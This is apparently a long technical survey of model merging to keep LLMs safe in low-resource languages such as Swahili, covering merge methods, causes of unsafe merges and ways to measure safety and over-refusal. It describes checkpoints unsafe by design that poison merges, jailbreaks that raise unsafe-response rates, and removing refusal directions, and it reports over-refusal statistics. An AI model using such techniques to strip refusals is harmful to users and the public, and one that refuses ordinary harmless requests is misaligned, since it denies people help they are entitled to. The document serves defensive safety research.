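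The experts' shares in the merged model were chosen by hand, through trial and error. SLERP and task vectors did not significantly improve on linear averaging. Giving one expert a larger share usually improved the model in that expert's domain, but the losses in other domains were much harder to predict.

The researchers left out one expert at a time and found that some experts interfered with others. To fix this, they added a little data from the other domains to each expert's training. They also traced some conflicts to small differences in style or formatting between the experts' shared data. They concluded that keeping the experts consistent mattered more than making each one as good as possible.

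Cohere combined merging with some data mixing. The multilingual expert's training data included safety examples in several languages, so that expert was less specialized than Shin and Hwang's language experts.

The researchers found that SFT was more efficient at making the safety expert safer, and that preference training was crucial for limiting over-refusal. Neuwinger and colleagues' results show the same pattern. *Command A* reports that the largest improvement in responding both safely and helpfully came from training after the final merge, so it is difficult to say how much of the finished model's safety came from merging.

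Cohere used merging to build Command A largely for organisational reasons. Separate teams could work at the same time, each with its own data and settings, and changing the balance between skills required no retraining. Merging took little compute, but testing the merged models took much more because Cohere tracked about 500 measures. A fair comparison with data mixing would have required training a second Command A on all the data together.

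Other developers combine experts without merging weights. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) describes how DeepSeek-V3.2 was fine-tuned on replies from its specialist models. MiMo Flash V2 instead generated its own replies and was trained on several teacher models' feedback on them. Fine-tuning on experts' replies works even when the experts have different vocabularies or architectures. But if a language expert answers harmful requests, the model trained on its replies will learn to do the same unless the developer filters them.

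### Choosing between the two

The choice between merging and training on mixed data often depends on which data the developer has. If someone else has published a good Swahili model but not its training data, the developer can't mix that data with safety data. Merging requires only the weights of the Swahili model, a safety-trained model and the base model they share. The developer could also train the Swahili model further on safety data, as Neuwinger and colleagues did with finished chat models, and accept some loss of other skills. If the developer has both the Swahili data and usable safety data, training on the mix is the simplest option and should at least be the baseline.

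Training two experts takes about as much compute as training one model on both datasets, so merging saves compute mainly when the developer later wants a different balance. Each new data mix requires another training run, while a new merge takes minutes. Neuwinger and colleagues trained Llama on 400,000 examples using 128 GPUs, and few groups working on a single low-resource language could afford to repeat that for five different proportions. Both methods require the same amount of testing.

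Merging is much more manageable for one or two languages than for dozens. Separate merges for 40 languages would produce 40 models to test and maintain, while merging all the language experts into one model risks the interference that Aakanksha and colleagues saw with six. With safety data in dozens of languages, a single training run on mixed data can cover all of them and apparently many others.

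Merging is most useful when one expert will need to change before the others. If a developer revises the rules on what a model should refuse, only the safety expert needs retraining, and the developer can merge it again with each existing language expert. A model trained on mixed data would need either retraining on all the data or further training that may erode its other skills. The new merged models still need a full set of tests, since a better safety expert doesn't guarantee a safer merged model.

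A developer can train on mixed data first and merge later if needed. Adding safety examples to the language training data, at perhaps 10 to 15% of the total, may produce a model that is good enough on its own. If not, that model can serve as the language expert in a merge.

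## When merging makes a model less safe

Merging doesn't damage refusals by itself. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) merged five task-specific models, built from safety-trained models, in all ten possible pairs. The merged models answered almost none of the harmful requests in AdvBench, an English test set.

When a merged model is less safe than its shared base, there are three likely causes, each of which needs a different remedy: one of the experts was already unsafe, the experts' changes conflict, or the model is too weak in the target language for English safety training to work in it.

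### An unsafe expert

The best-known work on this problem is *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024). According to *AlignMerge* (Roy, Patel and colleagues, 2025), its main finding is that a single unsafe expert can dominate the merged model's safety behaviour while leaving its scores on ordinary tasks almost unchanged. A developer who tests the model only on those tasks would miss the problem.

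Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LED-Merging*, provide an example. They merged Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a coding model from the same family and measured unsafe-response rates on two sets of harmful prompts:

| Model | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 21.50% | 18.67% |
| Coding expert | 61.25% | 90.40% |
| Merge by adding task vectors | 38.00% | 31.11% |
| TIES merge | 45.00% | 46.44% |
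| Model Stock merge | 17.25% | 12.67% |

Two of the merges were far less safe than the chat model. The third used Model Stock, a form of averaging, and was slightly safer than the chat model and better at coding than the other two. One bad model doesn't always make the merge bad, so it is worth trying another merging method before discarding an expert.

A language expert can be unsafe without anyone intending harm, simply because language training eroded its refusals. Bhardwaj and colleagues' description of this damage shows why a safety expert may not make up for it. Suppose language training moved one expert backwards along the safety vector by an amount λ, and safety training moved the other forwards by μ. With a safety share of $s$, the merged model moves by

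$$s\mu - (1-s)\lambda$$

This is positive only if $s$ is greater than $\lambda/(\lambda+\mu)$. If λ is 0.4 and μ is 0.1, an equal average moves the model by −0.15. The merged model is then safer than the language expert but less safe than the base. To improve on the base, the safety share would have to exceed 0.8. A small μ is quite likely when the shared base is a chat model that already refuses most harmful requests, since further safety training has less to add. This is only a rough guide, because real damage won't lie along one direction.

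Merging a chat model with a raw pretrained model can also make it less safe. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged two chat models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with their raw versions. Safety scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, fell as the raw model's share grew and levelled off near the raw model's own score. The paper calls the raw model a "safety floor" and argues that such a merge adds no new risk, because anyone can already download the raw model. But people who use a chat product still expect its refusals to work, even if an attacker could get a raw model elsewhere.

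Testing each expert before merging should reveal the problem, as long as the harmful prompts are in English as well as the target language.

One remedy is to repair the language expert before merging it with another model. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) recommends merging a fine-tuned model with its weights from before fine-tuning, which requires no safety data. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training it on maths problems. Merging with the chat model lowered the unsafe-response rate on DirectHarm, a set of harmful prompts, from 28.3% to 13.5%, while the maths score fell by only about one point. For a language expert, the equivalent drop would be in language ability.

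Hammoud and colleagues' remedy applies to methods that choose merge weights automatically by testing candidates on example data. They add synthetic safety examples to that data, so the search selects for safety along with the model's other skills. For a Swahili merge, some of those examples should be in Swahili, or the chosen weights may preserve only English refusals.

A downloaded checkpoint may also be unsafe by design. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows that such a model can refuse harmful requests normally on its own and still make a merged model unsafe.

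A sign error can have a similar effect. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that subtracting a safety vector from a safety-tuned model can remove its safety training. A script makes this error if it computes the safety vector as the base minus the safety expert, instead of the reverse.

### Conflicts between safety and ability

A merge can be less safe than both of its experts, which the presence of an unsafe expert can't fully explain. When Ma and colleagues used TIES to merge Mistral-7B-Instruct with a maths model, the merged model's unsafe-response rate on HarmBench was 62%, compared with 54.75% for Mistral and 46% for the maths model. Aakanksha and colleagues' DPO merges showed the same pattern in English. The likely explanation is dilution or sign conflict, where one expert's changes shrink or cancel the other's.

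SafeMERGE, LED-Merging and AlignMerge are designed to limit such conflicts. None includes a non-English test among its main results, and Ma and colleagues leave multilingual merging to future work.

SafeMERGE changes only the layers that fail a test. For layer $i$, it takes the difference between a chat model's weights and its raw version's, $V^i = W^i_{\text{chat}} - W^i_{\text{raw}}$, as a record of what safety training changed. It then compares the fine-tuning update $\Delta W_f^i$ with a projected version of itself:

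$$C^i = \frac{V^i V^{i\top}}{\lVert V^i \rVert_F}, \qquad \rho^i = \cos\left(\Delta W_f^i,\; C^i \Delta W_f^i\right)$$

If $\rho^i$ is below a threshold τ, the method blends the update with the safety expert's update to the same layer, $\Delta W_s^i$:

$$\Delta W^i_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\Delta W_f^i + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_s^i$$

Otherwise it keeps the fine-tuned layer. The best thresholds were usually between 0.6 and 0.8.

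Roughly, ρ measures how much of an update goes to the layer outputs that chat training changed. Suppose a layer has two outputs and chat training changed only the first. An update that changes the first output by 3 and the second by 4 has a ρ of 0.6, so a threshold of 0.7 would flag it. An update that changes the first by 4 and the second by 3 has a ρ of 0.8 and passes.

But an update of −4 and −3 also gives 0.8, because reversing the update reverses its projection too. The test therefore can't distinguish an update that strengthens the safety training from one that undoes it, although Djuhera and colleagues write that it catches updates opposed to the safety direction.

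The method nevertheless worked well in their experiments. They fine-tuned four chat models on school maths with LoRA and trained the safety experts on up to 2,500 of Bianchi and colleagues' examples. An earlier workshop version of the paper covered only Llama-2 and Qwen-2. These are the unsafe-response rates on DirectHarm:

| Chat model | Before tuning | After maths training | Safety data mixed in | SafeMERGE |
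|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.0% | 27.8% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3% | 28.3% | 12.5% | 8.8% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 18.2% | 25.3% | 13.7% | 8.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.2% | 22.1% | 12.5% | 10.1% |

Three of the four merges were safer than the original chat models, and their maths scores stayed within half a point of the fine-tuned models' or exceeded them. Mixing safety examples into the training data was the strongest competitor and required no merging. RESTA was sometimes safer than SafeMERGE but lost much more task ability. On medical questions, Llama-2 scored 55.2 before tuning, 72.6 after, 72.2 with SafeMERGE and 57.1 with RESTA.

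The test used to select layers also matters. When Djuhera and colleagues selected layers by Euclidean distance, which depends on the size of the changes, Llama-3.1's maths score fell to 42.1, compared with 78.5 for the cosine test. The original chat model scored 73.8, so the distance test must have done more than remove the new maths training, and the settings may have been poor. Shin and Hwang's method also selects layers by size of change, but it compares two experts and didn't cause a similar loss.

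A developer could apply SafeMERGE to a language expert by treating the language task vector as the fine-tuning update. This requires a raw and a chat version of the same model. The blended layers would still contain English safety training, so the method might protect English refusals without adding any in Swahili.

LED-Merging works on individual weights and has three steps:

1. Locate: run example data for each skill through the raw model and the matching expert, and score each weight by its size multiplied by the gradient, which estimates how much the prediction error depends on that weight.
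2. Elect: for each expert, keep only the weights that score highly in both models.
3. Disjoin: discard any weight that more than one expert has elected, then add the remaining changes to the base.

In the four-weight example used for the other merging rules, the language changes were (0.8, −0.5, 0.1, 0.2) and the safety changes were (0.1, 0.3, −0.4, 0.05). Suppose the merge selects weights 1 and 2 from the language expert and weights 2 and 3 from the safety expert. Both selections include weight 2, so it stays at its base value, and the merged changes are (0.8, 0, −0.4, 0). TIES would have kept the language change of −0.5 for weight 2.

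The published formula for the last step removes nothing when there are only two experts. It applies only to groups of at least two experts that are smaller than the full set, and no such group exists with two experts. Leaving out the step made a large difference in a two-expert experiment, so the code presumably differs from the formula. Anyone implementing the method from the paper would need to correct the formula.

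These are the results for Mistral, with GSM8K as the maths test:

| Model | Unsafe responses, HarmBench | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 54.75% | 50.19 |
| Maths expert | 46.00% | 75.36 |
| Merge by adding task vectors | 55.75% | 60.88 |
| LED-Merging without the last step | 63.00% | 72.93 |
| LED-Merging | 16.00% | 50.34 |

The last step made the merge much safer but removed almost all of the maths expert's contribution. On Llama-3, the chat model scored 81 on GSM8K and the maths expert scored 79, while their LED merge scored 50. The paper's abstract says the method preserves 95% of performance and cites a score of 52.39 for a three-expert merge, but that score is 66% of the maths expert's, as the paper says elsewhere.

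The Mistral merge is also oddly much safer than both of the models it combines. Ma and colleagues warn that a merge that can no longer follow instructions may look safe because it doesn't answer anything, so they leave out the safety scores of several other merges. Their Mistral merge still solves maths problems, so it isn't broken in that sense, but a test on harmless prompts would help show whether it refuses only harmful ones.

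AlignMerge turns merging into an optimisation problem. It starts from a chat model with weights $\theta_{\text{chat}}$ and looks for the change δ that minimises

$$\sum_k \lambda_k \lVert \delta - \Delta_k \rVert_G^2 + \lambda_{\text{align}} \lVert P_A \delta \rVert_{F_A}^2 + \lambda_{\text{bud}} \left[\max\{0,\, A_{\min} - A(\theta_{\text{chat}}+\delta)\}\right]^2$$

The first term keeps the merged model close to the experts, whose changes are $\Delta_k$. The second penalises movement in the directions that most affect safe behaviour, which Roy and colleagues estimate from safety prompts. The third applies only if a safety score $A$ falls below a minimum. This score is based on how well hidden states separate safe from unsafe behaviour.

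The first two terms have a simple solution for a single weight. Let $\bar\Delta$ be the experts' average change, $g$ the weight's importance to ordinary tasks and $f$ its importance to safety. Then

$$\delta = \frac{g}{g + \lambda_{\text{align}} f}\,\bar\Delta$$

With $g = 1$, $f = 4$ and $\lambda_{\text{align}} = 1$, the weight moves only a fifth as far as it would in a plain average. The penalty applies whether a change is good or bad, so it also shrinks the changes the safety expert learned. This makes the method better suited to preserving a chat model's existing refusals than to adding new ones in Swahili.

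On Llama-3-8B, AlignMerge gave toxic replies 8.3% of the time and lost little ability. Plain averaging gave them 22.7% of the time, and the safety expert 6.1%. Removing the third term raised AlignMerge's rate to 13.9%, but according to the formula it should have made no difference. The merge had a safety score of 0.71 without that term, and the minimum can't be higher than the chat model's own score of 0.62, so the term should have been zero. The experiments may have used a different minimum from the one in the paper.

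The comparison with SafeMERGE, which scored 11.8%, is also uncertain. Roy and colleagues describe SafeMERGE as comparing the fine-tuning update directly with the safety expert's update, but Djuhera and colleagues' paper uses a different test. Of the three methods, SafeMERGE has the best evidence so far and is the easiest to try, but its benefit for a language expert is untested.

### Too little knowledge of the target language

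A merge can also fail when both experts work well on their own. If the model represents harmful requests poorly in the target language, safety changes learned in English have little effect on how it handles them. The language expert also makes the model better at writing in that language, including when it answers harmful requests. The merged model may therefore become less safe than the base model, but only in that language.

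Even before any merging, chat models can be much more likely to comply with harmful prompts in Yoruba than in English. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* tested three models on 572 harmful prompts in each of 14 languages. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of them in English and 82.9% in Yoruba. Qwen2.5-7B went from 9.6% to 74.0%, and Gemma-2-9B from 0.4% to 56.6%. The replies were translated into English before a classifier judged them, which adds some error, but no other language came close to these rates.

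The models did have some refusal mechanism in Yoruba. Removing the English refusal direction from Gemma's hidden states raised its compliance from 57% to 87%, so its refusals relied partly on that direction. But adding the direction helped much less in Yoruba than in most other languages.

The researchers found that refusal directions were roughly parallel across languages, but that the models separated harmful prompts from harmless ones less clearly outside English. The harmful prompts that the models answered lay between the two groups. This would explain why a good English refusal direction isn't enough, since the model also has to recognise the request as harmful.

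Their measure of separation supports this only in part. For Llama, it was 0.50 in English and 0.32 in Yoruba but only 0.22 in German, even though the model complied with only 3.5% of harmful prompts in German. The researchers suggest that Yoruba prompts form compact groups, which raise the score despite being poorly separated. Oppong and colleagues' results for four other African languages also suggest that the directions themselves may be part of the problem.

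These experiments changed hidden states, not weights, but the same obstacle could explain why none of Shin and Hwang's Qwen merges in Swahili improved on the base model.

To distinguish this cause from a conflict, a developer can test the safety expert alone in the target language. If it refuses there but the merged model doesn't, the merge lost something the expert had. If the expert doesn't refuse either, different layers or a larger safety share probably won't help much, and a larger scale may just cause over-refusal in English. Safety examples in the target language are then more promising, even if they are machine translations. A base model that knows the language better may also help.

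### Matching symptoms to causes

The table compares a merged model with its shared base on the same harmful prompts in each language. More than one cause may apply. Damage can also appear only in English when the base already answered most harmful prompts in the target language, so it had few refusals there to lose.

| Where the merge is less safe | Likely causes | Next steps |
|---|---|---|
| In every language | An unsafe expert, a safety vector with the wrong sign, or experts from different bases | Test each expert alone, check the subtraction and the base, and repair or replace the unsafe expert |
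| Only in the target language | Poor transfer of English safety training, or language changes that override it | Test the safety expert in that language. If it refuses, change the merge settings; if not, add safety examples in that language |
| Only in English | Dilution or conflict affecting English refusals, or erosion during language training | Test the language expert in English, then try a larger safety share or another merging method |
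| Only in some harm categories | Chance, or gaps in the safety data | Test more prompts in those categories, and add training examples if the difference remains |

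## Testing the merged model in the target language

The measurements that show whether a merge worked, or why it failed, are much less reliable in Swahili than in English. Two judge models can give the same model scores that differ by 40 points, and a merged model can look safer only because it writes worse. It helps to decide which comparisons to make before running any tests.

### The comparisons

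The merged model needs at least four other models beside it:

| Compare the merged model with | To find out |
|---|---|
| The shared base model | Whether the whole procedure made the model safer |
| The language expert | How much safety the merge restored, and how much language ability it lost |
| The safety expert | Whether merging was necessary |
| A model trained on mixed data | Whether a simpler method does as well |

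A fifth model, the language expert averaged with the untouched base, shows how much the safety expert contributed.

Each model should get the same three kinds of test in both the target language and English: harmful prompts, harmless prompts that look harmful, and ability tests. With 315 harmful and 315 harmless prompts per language, six models produce 7,560 replies. Few teams could read that many, but a judge model can easily label them all.

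All the models should run with the same decoding settings and the correct chat template. Deng and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose the most likely token at each step, and got consistent results when they repeated the test with random sampling.

BELEBELE is convenient for testing ability because it has the same reading questions in 122 language variants, so a developer can compare Swahili scores directly with English ones. A fluent speaker can also test writing by ranking the models' replies to fifty ordinary requests without knowing which model wrote each reply.

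### Harmful prompts

Three public sets come up often in this research:

| Set | Prompts per language | Languages | Source of the non-English prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | 315 | English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili, Javanese | Native speakers translated the English prompts |
| Aya Red-teaming | Roughly 900 | English, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Serbian, Filipino | People wrote them in each language |
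| CatQA | 550 | English, Chinese, Vietnamese | Translations of the English questions |

MultiJail has the most careful translations. A second group of native speakers checked a sample, and Deng and colleagues aimed for a pass rate above 97%. CatQA has no low-resource language, and none of the three covers Telugu, Hausa or Yoruba. For those languages, a developer has to commission translations, or use machine translation and have a speaker check the output. A mistranslated prompt may no longer ask for anything harmful, and a harmless answer then counts as a success.

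Even a perfect translation carries over the English prompt's assumptions about what is dangerous. A translated question about an extremist group will usually name one known to Americans, and a slur with no English equivalent won't appear. In Aya Red-teaming, the prompt writers address this by including harms specific to their own culture and marking each prompt as a local or global harm.

Neuwinger and colleagues compared generic and local versions of their HarmBench prompts in Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba, Amharic and other languages. In Hausa, the newer version of Apertus-8B gave unsafe responses to 11.1% of the generic prompts and 38.6% of the local ones. The local set covers fewer requests, so part of that gap may come from which requests it includes.

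Hausa is an extreme case. Five of the seven leading models compared were safer on local prompts than on generic ones. But when only the names in the prompts were changed, fewer than half of the requests that produced a failure in either version did so in both. Testing with local prompts therefore finds different failures, even when it doesn't find more. Fifty to a hundred prompts written by speakers of the language would be a useful addition to any translated set.

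Results on plain requests are also a poor guide to how a model handles deliberate attacks. Deng and colleagues added an English jailbreak, instructions designed to get around refusals, to each MultiJail prompt. The 2023 version of ChatGPT's rate of unsafe responses rose from 0.6% to 72.1% in English, and from an average of 10.2% to 80.9% across the nine other languages. Anyone releasing a merged model to the public should test it both with and without a jailbreak.

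They also found that, without the jailbreak, 44.8% of the prompts drew an unsafe answer in at least one of the nine languages, more than four times the average rate for a single language. A merge may have damaged refusals in a language that nobody meant to change, so it is worth testing a few languages besides English and the target.

### Replies that only look safe

A model given a harmful request may neither refuse nor answer it. It may repeat the question, drift to another subject or write meaningless sentences. Deng and colleagues label such replies "invalid", separately from safe and unsafe ones, but they calculate the unsafe-response rate over all replies, so every invalid reply lowers the rate. When there are only two labels, as in Shin and Hwang's check of their judges, such a reply will usually count as safe.

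A merged model's unsafe-response rate can fall because the model has become worse at the target language rather than safer. Suppose a base model gives 110 unsafe replies to 315 Swahili prompts and refuses the rest, while a merged model gives 90 unsafe replies, 60 garbled ones and 165 refusals. The unsafe-response rate falls from 34.9% to 28.6%, but the merged model refuses 40 fewer prompts, and 35.3% of its 255 intelligible replies are unsafe.

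Separating invalid replies from safe and unsafe ones matters more for merging than for most other methods, because a bad merge damages fluency. An evaluation should report the share of each, along with the share of replies in the language of the prompt.

Some replies are hard to classify even when they make sense. *Who Bridges Safety?* includes a Swahili exchange in which a user asks how to use a firearm to commit a crime. The model says it has no information about that, then offers to explain how to use a firearm. The paper counts this reply as unsafe. Another judge might call it a refusal because of its opening words, so the instructions to the judge need to cover replies that decline and then help.

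### Checking the judge

Shin and Hwang tested their two judge models against people. They drew 50 harmful prompts at random for each language, had GPT-5 translate the models' responses into Korean, and asked annotators to label each response safe or unsafe. *Who Bridges Safety?* reports a different check, the agreement between two judge models, GPT-4o and Llama Guard 3:

| Language | Qwen3Guard and people | Gemma and people | GPT-4o and Llama Guard 3 |
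|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | – | 97% |
| Korean | 100% | 88% | 74% |
| Bengali | 86% | 80% | 67% |
| Telugu | 86% | 76% | – |
| Swahili | 70% | 64% | 65% |

Agreement is lowest in Swahili in every column. With 50 responses, the margin of error on 70% is about 13 points either way. The three-response gap between Qwen3Guard and Gemma in Swahili could therefore be chance, but Qwen3Guard's drop from Korean to Swahili is too large to be.

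The annotators read Korean translations, so nobody in this check judged the Swahili itself. A good translator can turn a garbled Swahili sentence into clear Korean, and some of the disagreement may come from the translation rather than the judges.

Even 70% may overstate the judges' accuracy. If people had labelled 35 of the 50 Swahili responses safe, a judge that called everything safe would also have scored 70%. Shin and Hwang don't report how many responses people found unsafe, or whether the judges more often missed unsafe replies or flagged safe ones. Without knowing which error was more common, it's hard to tell whether a measured rate makes a model look safer or less safe than it is.

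Take an imaginary judge that is right 70% of the time on unsafe replies and 70% of the time on safe ones. If the true unsafe-response rate is $t$, the judge will report

$$q = 0.7\,t + 0.3\,(1-t) = 0.3 + 0.4\,t$$

An observed rate of 44% then corresponds to a true rate of 35%. A perfectly safe model would still have an observed rate of 30%. Improvements also look smaller than they are, because a fall in the true rate from 35% to 10% would appear as a fall from 44% to 34%.

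For a judge that catches a share $s$ of unsafe replies and wrongly flags a share $f$ of safe ones, the correction is

$$t = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

Here the denominator is 0.4, so the correction multiplies sampling error by 2.5. With 315 prompts, the margin of error is about 5.5 points on the observed 44% but nearly 14 points on the corrected 35%, even if the judge's accuracy is known exactly.

Qwen3Guard rated 14.7% of the base Llama model's Swahili replies unsafe, while Gemma rated 55.9% unsafe. The imaginary judge could hardly have rated less than 30% unsafe, so Qwen3Guard's errors can't be spread evenly over safe and unsafe replies. It probably missed many of the unsafe ones.

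The agreement figures give a rough range for the true rate. If Qwen3Guard was wrong on 30% of the replies and every error was a missed unsafe reply, the true rate would be 14.7 + 30 = 44.7%. If Gemma was wrong on 36% and every error was a false alarm, it would be 55.9 − 36 = 19.9%. The true rate should then lie between 20% and 45%, though the range would be wider if it allowed for the small sample of 50. *Who Bridges Safety?* gives GPT-4o's figure for the same model on Swahili MultiJail as 37.8%, which falls inside this range.

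The best way to narrow that range is to have fluent speakers read some of the replies in the original language, drawing them separately from those the judge called unsafe and those it called safe. Suppose the judge calls 15% of replies unsafe and speakers agree about 90% of a sample of these. They then read a sample of the other 85% and find that 20% are unsafe after all. The estimated true rate is

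$$0.15 \times 0.90 + 0.85 \times 0.20 = 30.5\%$$

Checking even a hundred replies from each group would be far better than using an unchecked judge. The check has to cover every model in the comparison, because the judge may make different errors on each. For example, a judge that tends to pass garbled Swahili as safe will favour whichever merge writes the worst Swahili.

An average over several languages is no substitute for a test in the target language. *Who Bridges Safety?* reports that human evaluation of 1,000 samples gave an average agreement above 86% over ten languages, but agreement for Swahili alone could easily be much lower.

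### Sampling error and paired tests

Even a perfect judge leaves uncertainty about which prompts happened to be in the test. For an unsafe-response rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent prompts, the 95% margin is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

One of Shin and Hwang's fixed swaps on Llama had a rate of 23.2% in Bengali (73 of 315 prompts), with Qwen3Guard as the judge. The margin of error is 4.7 points, so the rate on similar prompts could plausibly range from 18.5% to 27.9%. Halving the margin would take four times as many prompts.

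Another of the paper's swaps, which took six bottom layers from the language expert instead of eight, scored 17.8%, or 56 prompts. If we treat the results as two separate samples, the difference of 5.4 points has a margin of error of 6.3 points, so it could be chance. But both models answered the same prompts, so we can use a paired test, which counts only the prompts on which they differed. The test leaves out prompts that are hard or easy for every model, because those don't help to tell the two apart.

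The paper doesn't publish results for each prompt, so suppose they came out like this:

| | Six-layer swap unsafe | Six-layer swap safe |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-layer swap unsafe | 47 | 26 |
| Eight-layer swap safe | 9 | 233 |

The models differ on 35 prompts, and the six-layer swap is the safer one on 26 of them. If the two were equally safe, each of the 35 would be a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would happen about six times in a thousand (McNemar's test). Comparing the models prompt by prompt leaves the difference at 5.4 points but reduces its margin of error from 6.3 to 3.6 points.

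The test assumes that the developer chose the two models before seeing the results, but the developer chose the six-layer swap afterwards, as the best of nine. A paired test also doesn't correct for a biased judge. If the judge favours one model's writing style, pairing makes the false difference look more certain.

The margin of error also needs adjusting for large sets of generated prompts. Neuwinger and colleagues' HarmBench test has roughly 2,900 generic harmful prompts per language, all variations on the same 200 requests. At a rate of 20%, the margin would be 1.5 points if all 2,900 prompts were independent and 5.5 points if they counted as only 200. The true margin is somewhere in between. A developer can estimate it by repeatedly resampling whole requests, with all their variations, and measuring how much the rate varies.

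The variations are still useful. When Neuwinger and colleagues filled in each HarmBench template once, 12.3% of the templates drew an unsafe response from the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model. When they counted every version, 29.9% drew at least one. More attempts are expected to find more failures, but the size of the increase shows how much a refusal can depend on the prompt's exact wording.

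### Harmless prompts that look harmful

To measure over-refusal, Neuwinger and colleagues use the harmless counterparts of their harmful prompts. They separate requests that a model can safely answer in full from those where a good answer would leave something out, and count refusals only in the first group, where refusing is clearly a mistake.

Measuring this in each language turned up differences that an English test would have missed. These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct:

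| Language | Unsafe responses to harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 8.0% | 0.7% |
| Dutch | 0.4% | 27.8% |
| Estonian | 2.5% | 19.8% |
| Swahili | 10.5% | 1.7% |
| Yoruba | 16.0% | 0.3% |

The model refuses more than a quarter of harmless requests in Dutch, the language where it does best of the five on harmful prompts. In Yoruba, it almost never refuses harmless requests, but it answers far more harmful ones than in Dutch. A high or low rate of over-refusal in English doesn't predict the rate in other languages. For example, the original Apertus-8B refused 20.9% of the harmless prompts in English and none in Yoruba.

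The reviewers who agreed with only 65% of these "harmless" labels worked in ten European languages or dialects and Chinese, so no Yoruba or Swahili speaker checked the prompts used for those languages' rows. Established test sets have similar problems. The same researchers' judge model classified about 20% of the supposedly harmless prompts in OR-Bench, a widely used over-refusal test, as harmful.

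*Who Bridges Safety?* used XSTest, an English set that includes 250 harmless prompts with alarming wording. After safety training in several languages, Qwen3-8B refused 14 of these prompts (5.6%), up from four (1.6%). The paper calls the new rate comparable to the original model's. It gives no breakdown by language, so the result doesn't show whether the model became overcautious in Swahili.

The same paper counted refusals on MMMLU, the general-knowledge test. No model refused more than 0.6% of the questions, before or after training. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B refused none of the MMMLU questions but 6.4% of the XSTest prompts. Ability tests can therefore miss unnecessary refusals, so a separate set of harmless prompts is still needed to measure them.

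For a language without such a set, a speaker can rewrite a few hundred of the harmful test prompts into harmless ones, changing as few words as possible. The developer can then count a pair as correct only if the model declines the harmful version and gives a useful, intelligible answer to the harmless one. A model that refused 80% of all prompts at random would respond unsafely to at most 20% of the harmful prompts, but it would get at most 16% of the pairs right.
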